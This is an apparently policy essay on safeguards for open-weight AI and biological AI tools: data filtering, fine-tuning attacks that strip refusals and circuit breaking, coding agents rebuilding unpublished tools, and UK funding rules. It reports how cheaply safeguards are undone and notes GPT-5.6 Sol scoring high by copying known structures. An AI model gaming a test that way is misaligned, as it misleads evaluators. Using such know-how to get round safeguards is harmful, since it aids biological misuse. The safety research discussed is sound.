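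In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a list of measures that developers could use alongside or instead of trained refusals. Some are changes to the model itself, such as removing harmful material from the training data, fine-tuning meant to make the model resist tampering, and adding marks to the weights that help investigators trace copies. Others are tools that developers publish with the model, such as content filters, which are trivial to switch off but can prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. The rest are procedures: auditing, documenting, releasing in stages, checking who the users are, withdrawing a bad model, and not publishing the weights.

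AISI ranked two of these highest, training data curation and full-access audits. In a full-access audit, the auditors get the weights and retrain the model as an attacker might, to find out the worst it could do, which testing only its answers would miss. An audit doesn't make a model safer, but the developer can use the results to decide whether to publish it. The rankings are the best guesses of AISI's safeguards researchers, and AISI staff had just co-written the main study in favour of data curation.

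### How filtering worked in Deep Ignorance

That study, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration between AISI, the non-profit research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. Fine-tuning can easily undo a model's training to refuse, because the dangerous knowledge is still in the weights. The researchers asked whether a model that had never learned that knowledge would be harder to misuse. As a stand-in, they used biology that is related to bioweapons but not dangerous in itself, and tested models' knowledge of it with WMDP-Bio, an existing set of multiple-choice questions.

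The researchers first filtered the training text, which contained more than 400 million documents. A program searched each document for about 6,000 technical terms typical of the subject and flagged those with two or more. Over 90 per cent had fewer and stayed in. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In a milder version, they did the same for most of the training, but in a short final phase a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents and kept the ones it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

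Next, they trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The control had the same design and was trained on the same amount of unfiltered text, so any difference in knowledge must come from the filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on the stand-in biology and about as well as the control on general tests, although the strictest filter slightly reduced their general knowledge.

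The team then tried to add the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers about the same biology. This ran for 10,000 steps (small adjustments of the weights) and about 300 million tokens, and took around 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models gained some of the knowledge, but still had noticeably less than the control had before any attack. The team also attacked models protected by circuit breaking, a leading method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Only a little fine-tuning returned those models to the control's level. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles broke that protection, but it added none of the missing knowledge to the filtered models.

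AISI says filtering can be "over 10x more effective" at resisting hostile fine-tuning than defences added after training. The figure compares how much fine-tuning each kind of model withstood, since earlier defences gave way within a few hundred steps at most. It does not mean attacks become ten times less likely or less harmful.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in the prompt. When the researchers included a summary of the relevant paper with each question, the filtered models did nearly as well as the control. Circuit breaking helped against this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the right text could also just read it, but this is less reassuring if the model can explain the text to a beginner.

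Filtering training data also seems to work only on knowledge. When other teams removed toxic text, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn rudeness or willingness to help with a crime from almost any text, whereas precise scientific facts come from few documents.

### Objections to relying on filtering

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not very much. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. The researchers think attackers would find it harder to get good training material, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise. That difficulty might stop a lone amateur, but probably not a state. In *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's blog post about the study, they say they don't expect filtering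 to withstand unlimited fine-tuning on good data, but hope it will be enough against attackers who have little of it.

The models were also small and weak. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on models with 6.9 billion weights, and left the effect of size to later work. Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024, has almost 60 times as many weights. The researchers stopped training once their unfiltered model got half the WMDP-Bio questions right. Multiple-choice questions are also a rough measure. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so the researchers removed questions that models could guess. The blog post invites others to attack the models to find weaknesses.

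A filtered model that can't help make a pathogen may also be less useful to someone developing a vaccine. The developer of a closed model could give trusted scientists a database of the missing material, but with an open model there is no way to limit such a database to those scientists.

*Deep Ignorance* tested filtering only on biology, but the strongest measurements of what open models can do concern cyberattacks. AISI lists cyber-offence among the subjects that developers could filter, but this would probably be harder than filtering biology, because finding flaws in software draws on the same skills as writing it. Models can also learn these skills through practice. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities this way, and filtering documents would not have prevented that.

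Finally, filtering depends on the developer. It has to happen before training, so it can't change models that people have already downloaded, and a company that wants a model to be good at a dangerous subject won't filter that subject out. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have all reported either exploring filtering or doing some, but none has published what it removed or how well the filter worked.

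## Biological AI tools and models built with public money

Much of what the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has written about AI misuse concerns biological AI tools. These models are trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. They predict how biological molecules behave or design new ones. Scientists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but the same abilities could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that most of these tools are open source and lack guardrails.

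Safeguards designed for chatbots don't work well for biological AI tools. A chatbot can refuse a request because the user's words often show what they want. A protein model receives a string of letters representing amino acids, which may look the same whether the user is designing a vaccine or a weapon. Zakaria (2026) adds in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that many of these tools need only modest computing power and openly available data, so limits on advanced chips do little to control them.

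Zakaria gives two examples of what the tools can do. Researchers designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed protein sequences could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and their finding led to better detection methods. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer defences such as screening to withholding models, so screening has to keep improving as the tools do.

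Most of these tools take specialist skill to use for now. Richard Moulange of CLTR told Transformer that this would change over the next few years, as AI agents learn to run sets of narrow tools for a user and explain the results in plain language.

### CLTR's advice, risk index and emergency powers

*How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues, summarises three recommendations that CLTR made to the government in a policy paper from before AISI changed its name. AISI should regularly review the scientific literature and consult experts to assess the risks of biological tools. AISI and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, should pay for work on safeguards, such as tools that refuse to produce harmful sequences. The science department should write guidelines for developers and ask them to make voluntary commitments.

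Smith and colleagues did not ask for regulation, because they thought nobody yet understood the risks well enough to say what a law should cover. They also thought testing the tools directly was not yet practical. One reason, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, is that someone might have to make a virus to find out whether a tool can design a dangerous one.

CLTR and the research institute RAND Europe later carried out a review of this kind, the Global Risk Index. According to Zakaria, the team identified 1,131 tools from 76 countries in eight categories, including protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They selected 57 of the most advanced, from 24 countries, and gave each a combined score for its misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability.

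RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 tools (23 per cent) "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they needed individual follow-up. Zakaria puts the open-source share of the highest-risk group at over 60 per cent, or at least eight of the 13 tools. These figures cover leading tools, so they don't measure the share of all biological tools that are dangerous. If availability raises a tool's score, the scoring method may also partly explain why so many Red tools are open source.

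Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a one-off index goes out of date quickly. RAND is building a successor that will update continuously and include a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk.

CLTR's other major proposal is for emergency powers. In September 2025 it published a report with 34 proposals for the government's planned AI bill. TIME reports that these included powers to make companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. Gevao adds in *Preparing for AI Emergencies* that CLTR wanted companies to report serious incidents and the government to publish a national AI security strategy.

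The power to restrict access would have little effect on open-weight models, because existing copies would keep working, but the rest of the plan would still help. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the plan, told TIME that it assumes "more dangerous models more widely deployed than you would ideally want". CLTR appears to have published nothing specifically on open-weight language models.

### Filtering in DNA and protein models

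Developers of open biological models who try to prevent misuse usually filter the training data. The makers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In 2025 researchers began testing how well such filtering works. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that it "may not be particularly effective", because fine-tuning quickly recovered the excluded knowledge in some cases. Other researchers improved some of Evo 2's risky abilities by fine-tuning it on viral genomes, but nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so they could not tell how much the filtering had reduced those abilities.

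AISI staff and outside researchers filled this gap in one of two biology studies that AISI announced on 26 October 2026. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained matching protein models with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They tested how well the models could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which parts of a folded protein touch.

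Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered versions on viral mutations, but 99 per cent as much on other mutations.

The damage was uneven, however. In the largest model, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about three-quarters of the loss on the hidden-parts test. Performance on the mutation test fell by almost nothing for the family that includes influenza. Performance tended to fall most for viral families that the unfiltered model handled well, so a filter may make little difference for a virus that the model would have handled badly anyway.

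Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one run of the longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*, the earlier study of filtered language models, would cost about $50. That attack recovered only part of the missing knowledge, but at that price, resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning seems less impressive. Neither figure includes the cost of finding suitable training material, though this hardly matters for proteins because most of the relevant data is already public.

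Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, and there is no benchmark yet for converting that skill into a risk of harm. They think longer training would have increased the effect of filtering. Undoing the filtering also took more resources in larger models, so filtering might work better in much larger ones.

General-purpose AI is also reducing the skill needed to get round safeguards on biological models. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that a non-expert using an AI coding agent got round Evo 2's filtering in a weekend. GovAI thinks the resulting risk is low because better biological models are already public.

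### Whether coding agents can rebuild unpublished tools

A developer who doesn't trust filtering can keep the tool private and publish only a paper about it. AISI and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, tested this approach in the second study, *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave AI coding agents the training data for a published tool and either the abstract or the full text of its paper. Each agent had 12 hours and one graphics chip to build a working version, without internet access.

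They chose three tools: a simple molecule designer whose code is private; ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape; and RFdiffusion3, a much more complex tool for designing protein structures. The table gives each agent's score as a percentage of the original tool's score, averaged over three attempts with the full paper.

| Coding agent | Weights | Private molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
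|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 100.7 | 109.5 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 99.5 | 90.5 | 99.6 (by copying) |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 99.2 | 92.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Open | 99.9 | 76.7 | 18.2 |

The agents matched the private tool and came close to or beat ProteinMPNN, at an average cost of $13 to $19 per attempt. None of them reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored high by looking up known protein structures instead of designing new ones, and the proteins from Claude Opus 5's best attempts almost entirely lacked a structural feature common in natural proteins. But the original RFdiffusion3 training code also scored zero in the same 12 hours, so the agents may have failed because they lacked computing power rather than skill.

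These scores cover only one function of each tool. A score above 100 means that the agent's copy did better than the original on that measure, but the copy may be worse in other ways. The agent may also have drawn on memory, especially with ProteinMPNN, where another AI model found signs of recalled details in 17 of 24 attempts. The private tool is better evidence of what the agent can do without recall, because only 3 of 24 attempts showed such signs, but it was also the simplest of the three.

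Publishing less detail didn't protect the tools much. For ProteinMPNN, the average score across all agents was 92 per cent with the full paper and 85 per cent with only the abstract.

Both studies suggest that access to data matters more than many developers assume. Muthupandiyan and colleagues supplied the training data, which an attacker would have to find. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a viral family to perform well on it, and learned little about it from other families. Controlling new and sensitive biological data could therefore offer more protection than withholding code, although it can't help with data that is already public.

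### What UK funders and UK law require

The UK government's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. UKRI awards grants for AI research, and the Sovereign AI Unit backs British AI companies.

The safety documents do not address the terms of this support. CLTR asks UKRI to fund research on safeguards but does not say whether grant holders should publish their models. GovAI's five recommendations of 2023 do not mention research grants, and AISI's list of safeguards is for developers. Any conclusion about what funders should require is therefore an inference from evidence about the models. What a team must publish depends on its grant or computing agreement.

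At least one project has used public computing without releasing its model. Maiwald and colleagues trained their protein models on Isambard-AI, then withheld the weights, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code because of the risk of misuse. This doesn't show what a university or start-up would have to do, because AISI is part of the government and may have different terms.

UK law does not appear to include a general power to stop a developer publishing weights. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported in August 2026 that testing before release was voluntary, and that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not rule out making it compulsory. Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reported that in September ministers were still exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national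 security, which suggests that they did not already have them. Older laws on weapons, terrorism and exports could still apply in particular cases.

On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with detailed rules to follow after consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. A power to inspect and test would not itself let the government forbid a model's publication, but test results could put pressure on a developer to hold back.

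### Should public funding require open release?

The simplest argument for requiring publication is that taxpayers have already paid for the model. If the weights stay private, a hospital or small company may have to pay again for something similar, or do without. Publishing the weights also costs the original team little compared with training the model.

A second argument is that other scientists need the model to check the results. A detailed paper partly meets this need. Maiwald and colleagues, for example, describe their data and methods well enough for another team to repeat the work, but that team would need a lot of computing power.

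Open models can also make the country less dependent on foreign companies, which can raise prices or withdraw a service. For this reason, the Centre for Future Generations wants European governments to direct public purchasing towards European developers of open-weight models. It also wants them to invest in safety. The Tony Blair Institute argues that much of the economic gain from AI goes to countries that build applications, which British companies could do with open models. But it warns that open source is not a "silver bullet".

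The consultancy Public First is more optimistic about the economics. Its *Capability, control and growth* proposes a tax credit for open-source AI that would cost £69 million a year, and forecasts a return of more than 20 to 1. The forecast covers open-source AI as a whole, so it gives little reason to publish the few models that might be dangerous.

These are good reasons to publish by default, but they don't justify a rule without exceptions. Such a rule would have forced Maiwald and colleagues either to publish models they considered risky or not to do the research. It might also discourage safety researchers from using publicly funded computers.

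The alternative is to check each model for risk and publish it unless there is a specific reason not to. *Beyond the Binary* proposes something similar for advanced models in general, with levels of openness that depend on the assessed risk. For most publicly funded models the check could be short, covering what data the team used, what the model could do after fine-tuning, and whether equally capable models are already public.

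A funder is well placed to run this check because it meets the team before training begins, when the team can still filter the data or plan for restricted access. Both are much harder once the model is finished. The funder is also more independent than an auditor that a company chooses for itself.

But funders may lack the expertise to judge which models to withhold, and a cautious committee could delay harmless models for months. Each decision would therefore need a deadline and a right of appeal, and the funder would have to give written reasons for withholding a model. AISI could advise on the difficult cases. CLTR's literature reviews would help with biological tools, which can be dangerous to test directly.

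### Strong Chinese models are already public

Anyone can already download GLM-5.2, which is only months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. A British university would therefore do little to hinder attackers by withholding a weaker language model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) similarly argues that restricting access will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated actors.

This argument is largely right for general language models, and it supports a quick check followed by publication. The check already compares a model with what is public, so a weaker model would pass. The argument would fail only if a publicly funded model were clearly better than the open alternatives at something dangerous.

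It works less well for biological tools. These are specialised, and their development is spread across many countries, so a small British team could produce the world's best tool for a particular task. A strong Chinese language model is no substitute for a tool trained on unpublished laboratory data. In AISI's study, the Chinese model Kimi K3 helped rebuild two of the simpler tools, but it had the training data, and it failed completely on the most complex tool.

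### Two invented cases

Suppose a university in Wales fine-tunes an open-weight language model on Welsh books, broadcasts and council records. It uses a small amount of time on Isambard-AI and wants schools and councils to be able to run the resulting model on their own computers.

The original model is already public and the Welsh text contains nothing about weapons, so the new version gives an attacker almost nothing. The team should publish the weights, along with whatever data copyright and privacy law allow. It should also test whether the model still refuses harmful requests in Welsh, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. Working refusals would benefit a school, even though a determined attacker could remove them. This recommendation would change if the original model were closed and its developer had shared it in confidence.

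Suppose a UKRI-funded team plans to train a protein-design model for vaccines on data including public viral sequences and its own unpublished measurements of how mutations affect a virus that infects people. The funder should ask for a risk check before training, because the viral data that makes the model useful for vaccines also makes it risky.

If public tools already work as well, withholding this one would achieve little, and the team could publish it. If the new model would be clearly better at predicting dangerous mutations, the team should keep the full version private and let vetted laboratories use it through a controlled service. The team could also train a second version without viral data and publish that. AISI's results suggest that this version would work almost as well on non-viral proteins.

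The protection the second version gives depends on which data were left out. Someone could cheaply add the public sequences back, but not the unpublished measurements, so the team would have to protect the measurements as carefully as the weights. The team should also consider what to include in the paper, though AISI's study suggests that leaving out details of the method would help less than keeping the data private.

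The funder would still have to use its judgement, because no test yet shows how much better a protein model must be before it becomes too dangerous to publish. The funder could set a date to review the decision, and release the full model if public tools become as capable or defences improve.
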